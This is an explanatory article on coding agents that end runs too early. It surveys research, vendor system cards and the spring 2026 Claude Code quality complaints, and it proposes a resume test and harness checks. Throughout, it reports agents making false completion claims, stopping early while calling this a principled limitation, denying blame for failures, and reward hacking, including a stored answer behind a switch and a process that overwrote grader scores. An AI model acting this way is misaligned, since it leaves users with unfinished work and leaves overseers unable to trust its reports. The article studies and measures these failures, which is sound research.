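# Coding agents that stop before the work is done: causes, forced continuation and training on complete trajectories

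## How a coding agent's run ends, and when the end comes too early

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop, using tools to read files, run commands and edit code. The program around the model, called the harness, passes it messages, runs its tool calls and controls when the run ends. Common harnesses include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. People leave these agents to work alone for minutes or hours, and a recurring complaint is that they stop before finishing the task, often while reporting success. Developers call this early stopping, premature termination or "laziness", but they do not always use these terms to mean the same thing.

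Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an unusually clear case of an agent stopping early in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They built 100 research tasks from published papers and ran each with eight combinations of harness and model, for a total of 800 runs. In one run, Alibaba's qwen3.7-max stopped in Claude Code after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had produced a hypothesis, a rejected alternative and a statement of what would prove the hypothesis wrong, but it had written no code and its result record was empty. It announced that it was stopping, that the first stage was complete and that it was ready for the next instruction.

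The agent's instructions required much more. They set out six stages, from forming an idea to reviewing the finished paper, and told the agent to complete the whole investigation and write two named files before it stopped. Each run had a budget of four hours, and the average run took 92 steps. The task was also feasible. On the same question, Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 built a simulation of 400 farmers over 12 seasons and delivered a complete but poor paper. Its conclusion followed from numbers that the agent had typed in itself, and it scored 0.14 out of 1. qwen3.7-max wrote and ran simulations on other tasks in the study, so it had the skill to begin this one.

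### The loop and its exits

Most harnesses run some version of the following loop.

1. The harness sends the model the task, a description of the tools and the record of the run so far.
2. The model writes a reply, which may contain a tool call, such as a request to run the test suite.
3. If there is a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the record and returns to step 1.
4. If there is none, the harness treats the reply as the end of the model's turn.

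The trajectory is the full record of the run, with every message, tool call and result in order. The stop action is what the model does to end the run. It is usually a reply without a tool call, but in some harnesses it is a call to a special "done" tool.

In a chat window, step 4 hands control to a person, who can answer a question or type "go on". In an unattended run, nobody is there to reply, so the run ends. A reply without a tool call can mean that the model has finished the work, has a question, or is reporting progress and intends to continue, but a simple harness treats all three the same way. In another run that Fei and colleagues describe, qwen3.7-max started some solar forecasts as a background job, said it would check the results when they came in, and asked what it should focus on next. The harness treated this reply as the end of the run, killed the job and recorded the run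 as having no result.

A run can also end for reasons outside the model. Harnesses cap the number of steps, the running time or the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The context window, which limits how much text the model can take into account at once, can fill up before the work is done. Software errors can also end a run. In one case, claude-sonnet-5 kept loading a large scanned PDF as images until the model's interface rejected the conversation with an error, and the run ended before the agent had written any output.

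The status the software records at the end does not reliably show which of these happened. On a heart-ultrasound task, claude-sonnet-5 began training a model in the background and ended its turn, relying on a tool that was supposed to wake it later. Its container shut down first, while the training log was still empty. The software recorded "success" because the process had exited without an error.

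### What makes an ending premature

In the following sections, premature termination means that the agent chooses to stop when it could still do more of the required work with the resources it has.

The first condition for a premature ending is that the agent chose to stop. A run that hits a time limit, fills its context window or crashes does not qualify, however little it delivered. One qwen3.7-max run had a working simulation and a usable finding after its first attempt, but the agent discarded them in favour of a better metric. It was still simplifying a slow second version when the harness killed the run after about 27 minutes. The agent managed its time badly and delivered nothing, but the ending was not premature because the harness stopped the run.

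A stop is premature only if the missing work was also required, which can be hard to decide. In one of the 800 runs, an agent reported that a simple forecasting model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. In its own review, the agent then called this finding "uninterpretable" because the neural network had barely trained. Retraining the network or adding a one-line baseline would have repaired the comparison, but the agent did neither and left the 22.4% in the abstract. It had been told to name the weakest point in its review and to hedge its conclusion honestly, but not to make repairs. A strict reader would call the run complete but badly reported, while a reader who takes "investigate this question" literally would say that the agent quit one step early. The choice between these readings could greatly change the number of runs counted as premature stops. Fei and colleagues found severe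 flaws that the agent had noticed and left uncorrected in 660 of the 800 runs, and they labelled 129 runs as premature termination.

Finally, a stop is too early only if the agent could have done the work. An agent that lacks a password, finds that a service is down, or meets a contradiction in the request that only the user can resolve is right to say so and stop. But if it could have worked around the obstacle, its report of being blocked is false and it has stopped too early. The opposite fault is over-persistence, which means continuing after the evidence in the run shows that effort alone cannot succeed.

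The same test applies to questions the agent asks the user. Asking is part of the work if the answer is necessary and somebody is there to give it. If the task already contains the answer, or the agent knows that it is running unattended, stopping to ask counts as stopping early.

By this definition, the solar-forecast run ended prematurely, since the agent could have waited for its own job. Fei and colleagues classify it instead as a failure to interact with the environment, because they sort failures partly by cause and the agent had mistaken a batch job for a conversation. The definition here deliberately leaves the cause open. The heart-ultrasound run is harder to classify, because an agent that relies on a promise to wake it has some reason to think its run is not over, and the software is at least partly at fault.

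Fei and colleagues describe premature termination as "giving up or raising exceptions at the first sign of execution friction". This is narrower than the definition above, and it does not quite fit their own example. The four-turn run met no friction because it had not executed anything that could go wrong.

### Inability, false reports and reward hacking

An agent can fail a task because it lacks the ability to solve it, rather than because it stops too early. On a weather-forecasting task, qwen3.7-max completed the analysis but reported a forecast error of 37.9 metres instead of about 26.9, because its code divided by the wrong dimension of the data. More turns would have helped only if the agent had used them to look for the bug. The two causes overlap in practice, since an agent that stops without checking its work will also miss errors it could have fixed. But clear cases of inability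 call for a stronger model, while clear cases of early stopping call for more work from the same model.

A false completion claim, a statement that the task is finished when it is not, is different from an early stop, though the two often occur together and people tend to confuse them. The four-turn agent stopped far too early but accurately reported that it had completed the first stage. An agent may also make a false claim without stopping early, if it tries every idea it has, fails to fix the last bug, and announces that everything passes. Both problems appeared in one run from the same study, in which deepseek-v4-pro skipped a robustness check and reported it as done. Its report described a catalogue of 30 passages from one text and 14 from another, but its code contained no such catalogue.

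Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a fault in the grader, which is whatever scores the model's output. Fei and colleagues give a clear example from a quantum error correction task that required searching many configurations for the best one. The agent submitted a program that returned a stored answer by default and ran the real search only when a switch was on, which it never was during scoring. The agent had put some ingenuity into this program, so the run was not lazy.

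In ordinary coding work, the problem is often milder. Yuqian Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes a pattern seen while training and evaluating large agents with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and high-scoring behaviour is made more likely. The agent reasons privately about which tests the evaluation will probably run. It writes a couple of easy tests of its own, passes them, declares the task done and ends the run, leaving edge cases untested and the real requirement unmet. In office work, the agent likewise guesses roughly what the user expects and, after very few steps, delivers something that only just meets that expectation, though it could have done considerably better.

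The agent decides for itself what counts as finished, and it sets that standard too low. Fu first thought this was reward hacking but then rejected the label. The agent does not rewrite a test so that it always passes, copy expected values into the code, force the program to exit early, tamper with the reward or game the rules in any other way, so a monitor that looks for cheating has nothing to flag.

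The line between unfinished work and a hack is thin. Fu borrows an example from MONA, a Google DeepMind study, in which an agent writes one correct but trivial test (an empty list should give back an empty list) and then a function that simply returns an empty list. The agent hasn't tampered with the test, but a function with a fixed return value is very close to copying the expected answer into the code, which Fu counts among the textbook hacks. A fair way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the code is a partial attempt at the task or a substitute for one.

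### Fu's remarks on remedy, cause and size

Fu writes that a "crude forced loop", a harness rule that refuses the stop action and sends the agent back to work, helps a lot with early stopping. Fu also suggests better data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training in which the model learns to reproduce example outputs. Fu calls the cause "still unclear" but favours reward seeking, a model's tendency to adjust its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The post adds that the problem tends to get worse as models become larger and more capable.

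These are one practitioner's observations, reported without run counts or rates before and after a remedy. They deserve some weight because Fu worked with such agents directly and describes behaviour specific enough to look for. They do not show how common early stopping is or how much either remedy helps.

The remark about size is the most surprising of them, and the counts by Fei and colleagues don't fit it well. Each model had 100 runs. Of the 129 runs that ended prematurely, 44 were by gpt-5-mini, a small model, 6 by Claude-sonnet-5 and 7 by Anthropic's larger Opus 4.8. Fei and colleagues also found superficial self-review, perhaps the study's closest match to Fu's easy tests, in 60 of gpt-5-mini's runs and 18 of Opus 4.8's.

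Still, this is weak evidence against Fu. Only gpt-5-mini ran in Codex, so it is unclear how much of its figure is due to the harness. An AI judge assigned the labels, and Fei and colleagues consider this group of them less reliable because they depend on interpreting the agent's reasoning. They also caution that time and token budgets may have contributed to early stops. A better test would compare several sizes of one model family in one harness, on tasks that all of them can do.

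### What developers report about their own models

The phrase "agentic laziness" dates back at least to October 2025, when Anthropic used it in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, a document reporting the company's tests of the model. Anthropic applied the phrase to models that stop working on a problem prematurely, give incomplete answers or cut corners. It is broader than premature termination, because an agent can cut corners in a run that doesn't end early.

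The remark comes from a passage about context windows. As models became more capable, their runs during training more often filled the context window, which was 200,000 tokens for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic therefore trained the model with precise information about how much of the window it had used, so that it would learn to wrap up near the limit and keep working when the limit was far off. The company found this intervention, "along with others", effective against laziness. It did not describe the others there, and how much of the gain came from the context training is unknown.

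By the spring of 2026, persistence had become a selling point. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the model as asking for less guidance and says it "keeps going until it's done". A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 still listed "excessive hesitation and early stopping" among the themes of feedback from people who had tried the model before release. The model often paused to ask unnecessary questions. It also told users to go to bed, which Anthropic calls a strange recurring issue. None of the feedback was entirely new compared with earlier models, and Anthropic warns that some of it does not match its own measurements.

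The same card includes a review in which another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, compared a draft of the alignment chapter with the company's internal discussions. The review mentions a pattern, prominent inside the company, of Opus 4.8 stopping early and presenting this as a principled limitation. It adds that evidence from the model's internal activity reportedly suggested that Opus 4.8 was aware of the shortcut. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable, but it is a second-hand account written by a model, and it gives no frequency. If it is accurate, Opus 4.8 sometimes falsely reported being blocked, rather than honestly misjudging where the task ended.

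Opus 4.8 also reported on its own work much more truthfully than its predecessors. In a test of dishonest reports about coding sessions, Anthropic measured roughly a fivefold drop relative to Mythos Preview and nearly a seventeenfold drop relative to the older Sonnet 4.6. A model can apparently become far more honest about its work while users still complain that it stops too soon, which is a practical reason to count false claims and early stops separately. Anthropic released Opus 4.8's successor, Claude Opus 5, in July, and its *System Card* (2026) claims gains in agentic coding and long stretches of knowledge work. Those gains could reflect fewer early stops, better work in the runs the model finishes, or both.

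## Measuring whether a run stopped too early

Fei and colleagues used an AI judge to decide which of their 800 runs had stopped too early. A judge can detect missing work from a trajectory, but it can only estimate whether the agent would have done that work if it had continued. Restoring the run at the point where it stopped and letting the agent continue tests this more directly.

### The resume test

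The test needs a harness that can save and restore a run, and a set of hidden tests, which the agent never sees.

1. Record how each run ended, and separate the agent's chosen stops (including questions to an absent user) from crashes and limits.
2. Save the files and the conversation, then run the hidden tests on a copy of the files. Keep the results from the agent.
3. Restore each chosen stop that failed the tests and send a neutral message, such as "continue". Give every resumed run the same extra budget.
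4. Run the hidden tests again when the agent stops or the extra budget runs out.
5. Do the same with a sample of the chosen stops that passed, and count how many now fail.

The message has to be neutral because "two tests still fail" would give the agent information it lacked when it stopped, and any later success might be due to that information. Even "continue" implies that the work may be unfinished, so the correct runs should get the same message.

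The agent's own tests are a poor substitute for hidden ones. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which covers chains of coding requests, agents ran tests before almost every submission. Submissions made after the tests passed failed the hidden checks 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions.

The hidden tests also need protection from the agent's code, because otherwise a run that passes by cheating would count as a correct stop. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found attempts to exploit the environment or the grader in 13.8% of 1,300 runs. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) describe attacking their own graders while building a benchmark. In one attack, a background process overwrote the score with a pass. Their graders now run in a separate container on a copy of the agent's files and send the score through a channel the agent cannot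 write to.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer runs an agent on 100 tasks and then resumes every chosen stop. The numbers here are invented.

| How the run ended | Runs | After resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped, work correct | 40 | 37 still correct, 3 broken |
| Agent stopped, work wrong | 45 | 15 correct, 30 still wrong |
| Run hit a limit | 15 | not resumed |

The false completion rate is the share of completion claims that are false. If every chosen stop comes with a claim of success, the rate is 45 / (40 + 45), or 53%. The calculation excludes the 15 runs that hit a limit because they contain no completion claim.

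Resuming repairs 15 runs and breaks 3, raising the number of correct tasks from 40 to 52, a net gain of 12. The net figure is the relevant one for a developer who wants to build continuation into the harness. In ordinary use there are no hidden tests to identify the correct runs, so the harness would have to resume those too.

Only the 15 repaired runs show a recoverable premature stop. In each of them the agent chose to stop while required work was missing, and then did that work without being told what was wrong. (A strict tester would also check that each run finished within the budget it had left when it first stopped, and would run the tests twice on unchanged files to rule out flaky results.)

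The 30 runs that stayed wrong may or may not have stopped too early. Some of those agents may have been unable to solve the task, misread a requirement, or lacked information that nobody gave them. Others may simply have repeated that the work was done, in which case they perhaps stopped early twice. The 53% is therefore the rate of false claims, and the number of premature stops is somewhere between 15 and 45, judging by the hidden tests.

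Samples of this size give only rough estimates. The 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) is about 21% to 48% for the 15 repairs in 45 runs, and about 3% to 20% for the 3 breakages in 40. I expect many testers to resume too few correct runs, even though the estimated breakage rate is the less precise of the two relative to its size.

### Formal definitions and failure taxonomies

Resuming runs costs money, and researchers more often label the records of finished runs. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, built a tool called AgentScope for this purpose. It turns a trajectory into a graph of steps and uses a language model to check the graph for ten kinds of failure. Premature termination has occurred when the following is true:

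¬ goalMet(output_last, endReq(H))

H is the whole conversation history, and endReq(H) is the set of requirements for ending the task that the tool extracts from H. goalMet is a yes-or-no judgement on whether the agent's last output meets those requirements, and ¬ means "not". The formula therefore means that the agent stopped before its last output met the requirements.

This formula is broader than the definition of a premature stop used so far. It doesn't require that the agent chose to stop or could have done more, so a run killed by a time limit can satisfy it. It may also miss some cases. The judgement concerns the final output, so an agent whose final message has all the required parts could pass even if the code behind it is broken. Bi and colleagues use "termination miss" for the opposite fault, in which an agent keeps acting after producing its final answer.

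Bi and colleagues tested AgentScope on 303 trajectories, each made by inserting a known failure into a successful run. AgentScope identified the right kind of failure in 42–46% of them, compared with 18–21% for a language model given the list of failure types and the whole trajectory at once. These averages cover all ten kinds of failure, and Fei and colleagues used a different judge, so the error rate does not apply to Fei and colleagues' 129 premature stops. Still, the low accuracy is a good reason to check a sample of any automatic labels by hand.

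Other taxonomies classify early stopping differently. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 36 types of agent exception collected from 55 studies, including "Stopping Too Early", a fault in task flow that can arise during planning or execution. *Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing list of 14 error modes, some of which are failures of verification, such as skipping a necessary check. Kong, Zhang and colleagues inserted these errors into successful runs to generate 9,533 faulty ones. Runs made this way are useful for training and testing diagnostic tools, but they cannot show how common a failure is, because the researchers decide how often to insert it.

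### False reports in real sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest source of evidence from ordinary work. It covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. The developers had published their logs or opted into public logging. Some used an agent inside a code editor, and others used one from the command line.

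GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In a second pass, the same model removed episodes that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. The model then labelled each episode with one or more types, and its labels matched the experts' in 84% of a sample of 100.

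Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the episodes (20.36% in editor sessions and 26.66% in command-line sessions). It was the third most common type, after violating an explicit constraint (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%). Typically the agent said that a feature worked or a deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed otherwise.

The 22.58% is a share of the episodes in which a developer visibly objected, not of all sessions or completion claims. The data therefore can't give a false completion rate, because they leave out false claims that nobody noticed and all the true ones. The log also showed no cause for about half of the false reports.

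Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of episodes, even as the overall rate of episodes per user message fell. I would be cautious about the growing share, because the rise is statistically significant in the pooled data but not within editor or command-line sessions separately, and command-line sessions were concentrated in the later months.

Across all episode types, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution. This resembles a resume test, but a developer who objects usually tells the agent what is wrong. Recovery after a bare "continue" would be better evidence that the agent could have finished unaided.

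### Agents that keep working after the task is solved

In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) looked for the opposite behaviour, stopping too late, and found a lot of it. Their agents worked on SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which an agent fixes a real issue in an open-source project. After every step, the researchers saved the agent's patch, the difference between the current code and the original. After the run, they scored every distinct patch with the official tests. The agent never saw the results, so the measurement could not affect its behaviour.

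Let S be the step at which the agent stops, and F the first step whose patch passes the tests. Cim and colleagues define three quantities:

- time to first correct patch: TTFCP = F
- termination lag: TL = S − F
- normalised termination lag: NTL = (S − F) / S

An agent that has a correct patch at step 10 and stops at step 50 has a termination lag of 40 steps and a normalised lag of 80%.

The core experiments used two open models, Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2, with limits of 100 and 250 steps. Each model attempted the 500 Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, which cover nine languages.

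| | Qwen3-Coder, Verified | Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | Laguna-XS.2, Verified | Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 43.8% | 22.3% | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| First correct patch (median step) | 30 | 34 | 38 | 50 |
| Final step (median) | 48 | 54 | 95 | 108 |
| Termination lag (median steps) | 16 | 18 | 57 | 56 |
| Normalised lag (median) | 35% | 37% | 60% | 54% |
| Correct patch broken at the end | 1% | 8% | 5% | 8% |

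The medians describe solved runs, while the last row is a share of all runs that ever reached a correct patch. In the typical solved run, 35–60% of the steps came after the agent had fixed the issue. Newer commercial models showed the same pattern, with a median of 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna on Verified. The median for Qwen3-Coder in a second harness was 37%.

Agents spent most of the extra steps on running tests, writing checks and building the project (48–63%), and on reading files and searching the code (15–29%). In most settings they rarely edited the source further, but these edits sometimes did harm. In 31% of the Multilingual runs where Laguna-XS.2 had reached a correct patch, it broke the patch and then repaired it. In another 8% of those runs (roughly 12 of the 300 tasks), it broke the patch and the run ended with the task unsolved.

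In those 12 or so cases, the agent went on too long. An ordinary final score would record them as plain failures. If the agent were resumed, it might even repair some of them, and a resume test would then count those as premature stops. Saving the patch after every step, as Cim and colleagues did, lets a tester tell these cases from premature stops and other failures.

This is consistent with the evidence of premature stopping, because termination lag is defined only for runs that reached a correct patch. Other runs have no F to subtract. Qwen3-Coder left 56% of the Verified tasks unsolved, and any premature stops would be among those runs. The same model could take 16 steps to recheck a finished repair and stop halfway through a harder one. In the invented example, all 40 correct runs could have a long termination lag while 15 others stopped too soon.

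The tasks were also short, which left little room to stop halfway. Repairing one issue often takes a single edit. On Verified, Qwen3-Coder's first edit was correct in 82% of the runs that ever reached a correct patch. Building a whole library, by contrast, involves dozens of separate requirements, and an agent can overlook or abandon any of them.

Some of the lag is useful, because the agent cannot know whether the hidden tests pass, and checks that look redundant after a correct patch might expose a wrong one. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) compares stopping rules that use only what the agent can see. Under one rule, the agent submits at the first passing self-test. Under another, it waits until it has rerun its tests without changing the patch. The paper measures these rules against an ideal rule that uses the hidden tests in hindsight. In the study by Cim and colleagues, each run was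 a single attempt, and they measured steps rather than cost, so the possible savings in money are uncertain.

### Rates on long tasks

*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) gives some of the earliest rates of premature stopping on long tasks. In each of its 104 tasks, an agent starts with an empty workspace and a specification averaging about 18,800 tokens, and must build a complete Python library. The original project's tests grade the result.

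The benchmark separates two kinds of incomplete run. "Early termination" means the agent called its finish tool in fewer than 100 turns. "Non-finish" means it never called the tool, because it stopped to wait for a user or reached a system timeout.

| Model | Early termination | Non-finish | Average tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 21.7% |
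| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 37.0% |

The benchmark's analysis attributes GPT-5's high non-finish rate to its tendency to set up part of the project and then ask whether to proceed. Runs that ended with such a question count as premature stops, but the non-finish rate also includes timeouts, which do not.

The cut-off of 100 turns is crude because it counts an agent that finishes a correct library in 90 turns as stopping too early, but not one that gives up after 150. About 102 of Claude Sonnet 4's 104 runs ended with a call to the finish tool, and at most 5 of those passed every test. If completion means passing every test, at least 95% of its completion claims were false, even though it appears to have almost no stopping problem under the cut-off.

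These models are now well behind the best ones. The best score on NL2Repo-Bench in 2025 was 40.2%, whereas *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 75.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 56.8. Newer agents evidently finish more of the work, but the scores do not measure how the runs ended.

Agents still stop early on harder benchmarks. SWE-Marathon sets 20 tasks that would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, and gives agents 2 to 10 hours for each. Every combination of model and harness solved fewer than 30% of them. Desai and colleagues list premature termination, poor self-checking and declaring the task infeasible as frequent causes of failure.

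The most informative recent figures on early stopping come from Multi-step SWE. It has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 large requests on one codebase, with a limit of two to four hours per request. Nine models each attempted every task four times. Only 12% of failed requests ran to within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the models, the median failed request used 24–37% of its time and left 77–93 minutes unused.

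Zeng and colleagues labelled a sample of 2,157 final reports to see why agents had stopped. In 52% of failed requests, the agent reported the work as complete and mentioned no shortcomings. In another 26%, it listed failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Agents blamed the time limit in only 3% of the reports, and the remaining 19% of failed requests ended without a final report.

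These figures also give a false completion rate, which is the share of clean completion claims that agents made on requests they had failed. Agents failed 65% of all requests, and they claimed clean completion in 52% of the failures and 73% of the successes. The rate is therefore (0.65 × 0.52) / (0.65 × 0.52 + 0.35 × 0.73), or 57%, only 8 percentage points below the failure rate for all requests.

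Models differed widely, though they also ran in different harnesses. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 43% of requests overall, but only 26% of its clean completion claims were wrong, so a claim was some evidence that the work was done. Grok 4.7 failed 86% of requests and was wrong in 82% of its claims, which made them almost no help in identifying finished work. Claude Opus 5.5 also reported gaps in 68% of its failed requests, the highest share of any model, but it too stopped with time left.

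The 26% that stopped with a list of known gaps are the best candidates for premature termination, because the agent knew that work remained and had time to attempt it. It is less clear whether it could have succeeded. Each request builds on the agent's own earlier code, and agents passed only 14.1% of requests that followed a failure, against 70.2% of those that followed a success, so some of the gaps may have been impossible to fix in an hour. Failed sessions also lasted about as long as successful ones on the same request with the same model.

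In one case, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's program returned "not a number" where the documentation specified 0. The agent accepted the result because the inherited code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. A bare "continue" might not have helped, since the agent had already seen the evidence and dismissed it. Zeng and colleagues say they cannot tell from their runs whether a larger budget would help, because failing agents seldom used up the one they had. A good first test would be to resume the requests that ended with a list of known gaps.

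## Checking the software and the context window first

A length limit, a lost connection or a new default setting can leave a run unfinished and make the model look lazy. A developer can check for most of these causes in an afternoon. Finding out whether training gave the model a low standard for finished work takes far longer, and the answer is of little use if the harness was cutting runs short.

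These causes are also hard to tell apart from outside. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design of the company's hosted agent service, in which the harness, its log and the agent's files shared one container (an isolated environment on a server). When a session got stuck, engineers could see only its stream of events, where a harness bug, a lost packet and a dead container all looked the same. To learn more, they had to open a shell inside the container, but they usually couldn't because it often held users' data.

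### Six checks and a comparison for each

The checks below go roughly from least effort to most. Each compares runs that differ in one thing and, where possible, use the same task and model. Agents vary from run to run, so each side of a comparison needs several runs.

1. Read the logged stop reason. Model interfaces generally return a code with each reply that shows whether the model ended its turn, asked for a tool or ran into a limit. Some harnesses discard the code and log only their own status. Compare the codes of the suspicious runs with those of runs that finished properly. Only a normal end of turn, or a call to the "done" tool, points to a choice by the model. The harness may also have paused for permission when nobody was there to give it. Claude Code's changelog lists a change that keeps scheduled runs from stopping at the prompt of an account-email check.

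2. Look for output limits. Many harnesses cap the length of a single reply, separately from the context window. If the cap cuts a reply off before its tool call is complete, a simple harness finds no tool call and ends the run. Restore the run at that reply and raise the cap. If the tool call now appears, the cap was the cause.

3. Look for errors that the harness read as endings. The heart-ultrasound run, whose container shut down while its status read "success", is one example. Resume the run from its log in a fresh container and see whether it carries on. Anthropic later built this into its service. The harness now runs outside the container, so a dead container reaches the model as a failed tool call, which the model can retry. The log sits outside the harness too, and a new harness can pick up from the last event.

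4. Compare system prompts and effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. Run the same tasks with the same model on the old and new versions of the harness, then undo the differences one at a time. The text to look for may not be in the main prompt. rentierdigital's *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* blames three sentences that Claude Code adds to every file it reads for a series of complaints in April 2026. In these, subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) read a few files, reported an instruction not to extend the code, and stopped. This is a personal blog and a weak source, but anyone who can remove the sentences can test the claim.

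5. Check for lost reasoning or memory. Harnesses delete or summarise old messages to save space, and a requirement can disappear with them. The log may still contain it, so the thing to inspect is the exact text that the harness sent to the model on its last turn. Run the task once with the full history and once with the trimmed one.

6. Check the remaining context. Run the same task with a larger stated budget, and see whether the agent still wraps up at the same point.

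Running the same model in another harness tests several of these possible causes at once. If the early stops disappear, the first harness or its prompt caused them, and the narrower comparisons can show which part was responsible. If they persist, the cause is probably in the model or in something both harnesses share, such as the provider's servers.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Few developers run these comparisons before they complain, and without them even the best-documented complaint about early stopping left much in dispute. On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip maker AMD, filed issue 42796 on Claude Code's public GitHub page, stating that the February updates had made the tool unusable for complex engineering. According to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, she and a collaborator, Ben Vanik, had been running more than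 50 agent sessions at once on compilers and graphics drivers.

Claude Opus 4.6 used Vanik's logs to write the analysis in the issue. Vanik published his own copy, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), with the script that produced its best-known figure. The logs cover 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April.

| | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
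|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Reading less before editing is a different fault from stopping early, though an agent that does less of everything would show both. The evidence on stopping comes from Vanik's script. Claude Code can run a user's script whenever the model tries to end its turn. Vanik's script searched the model's last message for more than 30 phrases, such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue". If it found one, it blocked the stop and sent the model a correction, for example telling it that sessions are unlimited and to keep working. If the model tried to stop again in the same turn, the script allowed it, to avoid an endless loop.

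The script caught 173 phrases in 17 days from 8 March and none before. The breakdown by category is as follows.

| Category | Count | Example phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility for a failure | 73 | "not caused by my changes" |
| Asking permission to go on | 40 | "want me to keep going?" |
| Premature stopping | 18 | "natural checkpoint" |
| Labelling a fault as a known limitation | 14 | "future work" |
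| Citing the length of the session | 4 | "continue in a new session" |

These add up to 149, and the daily counts in the same document add up to 176. Neither matches the stated total of 173, which is a reason to treat all the figures as approximate. News reports usually described the 173 as times Claude tried to quit or dodge work, but only 18 are labeled premature stopping. Under the definition used so far, many of the 40 requests for permission also count, because the answer was already in the task. The 73 denials are harder to judge. If the failing test really was broken before the agent started, the denial is accurate and the script's correction ("YOUR work caused it") is false.

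The script files each message under the first phrase that matches, and it checks the denials first. A message that blames an existing bug and then suggests a good stopping point therefore counts as a denial, so the 18 may be too low. But the script would also match a final message that mentions a "known issue" after the work was finished. Vanik did not test how much work remained at each stop, or whether the agent completed it after the correction.

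The count of zero before 8 March is the least reliable number. The document gives no installation date for the script and describes it as unnecessary in the earlier period, so it may not have been running. The percentages in the first table also imply that the workload grew from about 1,200 edits in the first period to 14,900 in the last, so the raw count of bad endings would have risen even if the agent had not changed. But the middle period already had about 14,400 edits. If the script was running then and caught nothing, something other than the workload changed around 8 March.

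### What Anthropic found

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic and posts as bcherny, replied on 6 April. The analysis had linked the decline to a change, rolled out between 5 and 12 March, that hid the model's reasoning from users. Cherny said this affected only the display, not the reasoning, and pointed to two other changes. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code had adopted adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason on each turn. In early March, it had lowered the default effort from high to medium.

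On 23 April Anthropic published a post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the wider complaints to three changes. The first was the lower default effort. The second was a bug in a feature meant to save money on sessions idle for over an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when the user came back, but it kept deleting it every turn, so the model worked with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The third was a pair of length limits in the system prompt, which told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more.

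Their dates limit what each change can explain in Laurenzo's data.

| Change | In force | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 launches with adaptive thinking | From 9 February | The fall in file reads from mid-February |
| Default effort drops from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Stop phrases from 8 March, if the sessions used the default |
| Claude Code deletes old reasoning every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices in the last week of the logs |
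| System prompt limits the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Nothing, because the logs end on 1 April |

Most of the drop in reading came before any of the three changes in the post-mortem. The agent read 5.2 files per edit in the week of 9 February and 2.8 a week later. The launch of Opus 4.6 fits that timing best, but it introduced a new model and a new way of allocating reasoning at the same time. The analysis does not separate sessions by model, so some of the good early ones may have run on the previous Opus. In that case, the drop partly reflects a difference between two models, and no setting in the harness would fully restore the old behaviour.

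The stop phrases began four days after the default effort was lowered, so the timing fits. However, the report's author said in the Hacker News discussion of the issue that the sessions had run at maximum effort with adaptive thinking switched off. Laurenzo also wrote, in a comment that vibecodehq quotes, that no combination of effort settings had changed the tendency to stop or take the easiest path. The two later changes Anthropic named can't explain the 173 phrases, because they began after the count ended on 25 March. If both comments are right, the lower default effort doesn't explain them either.

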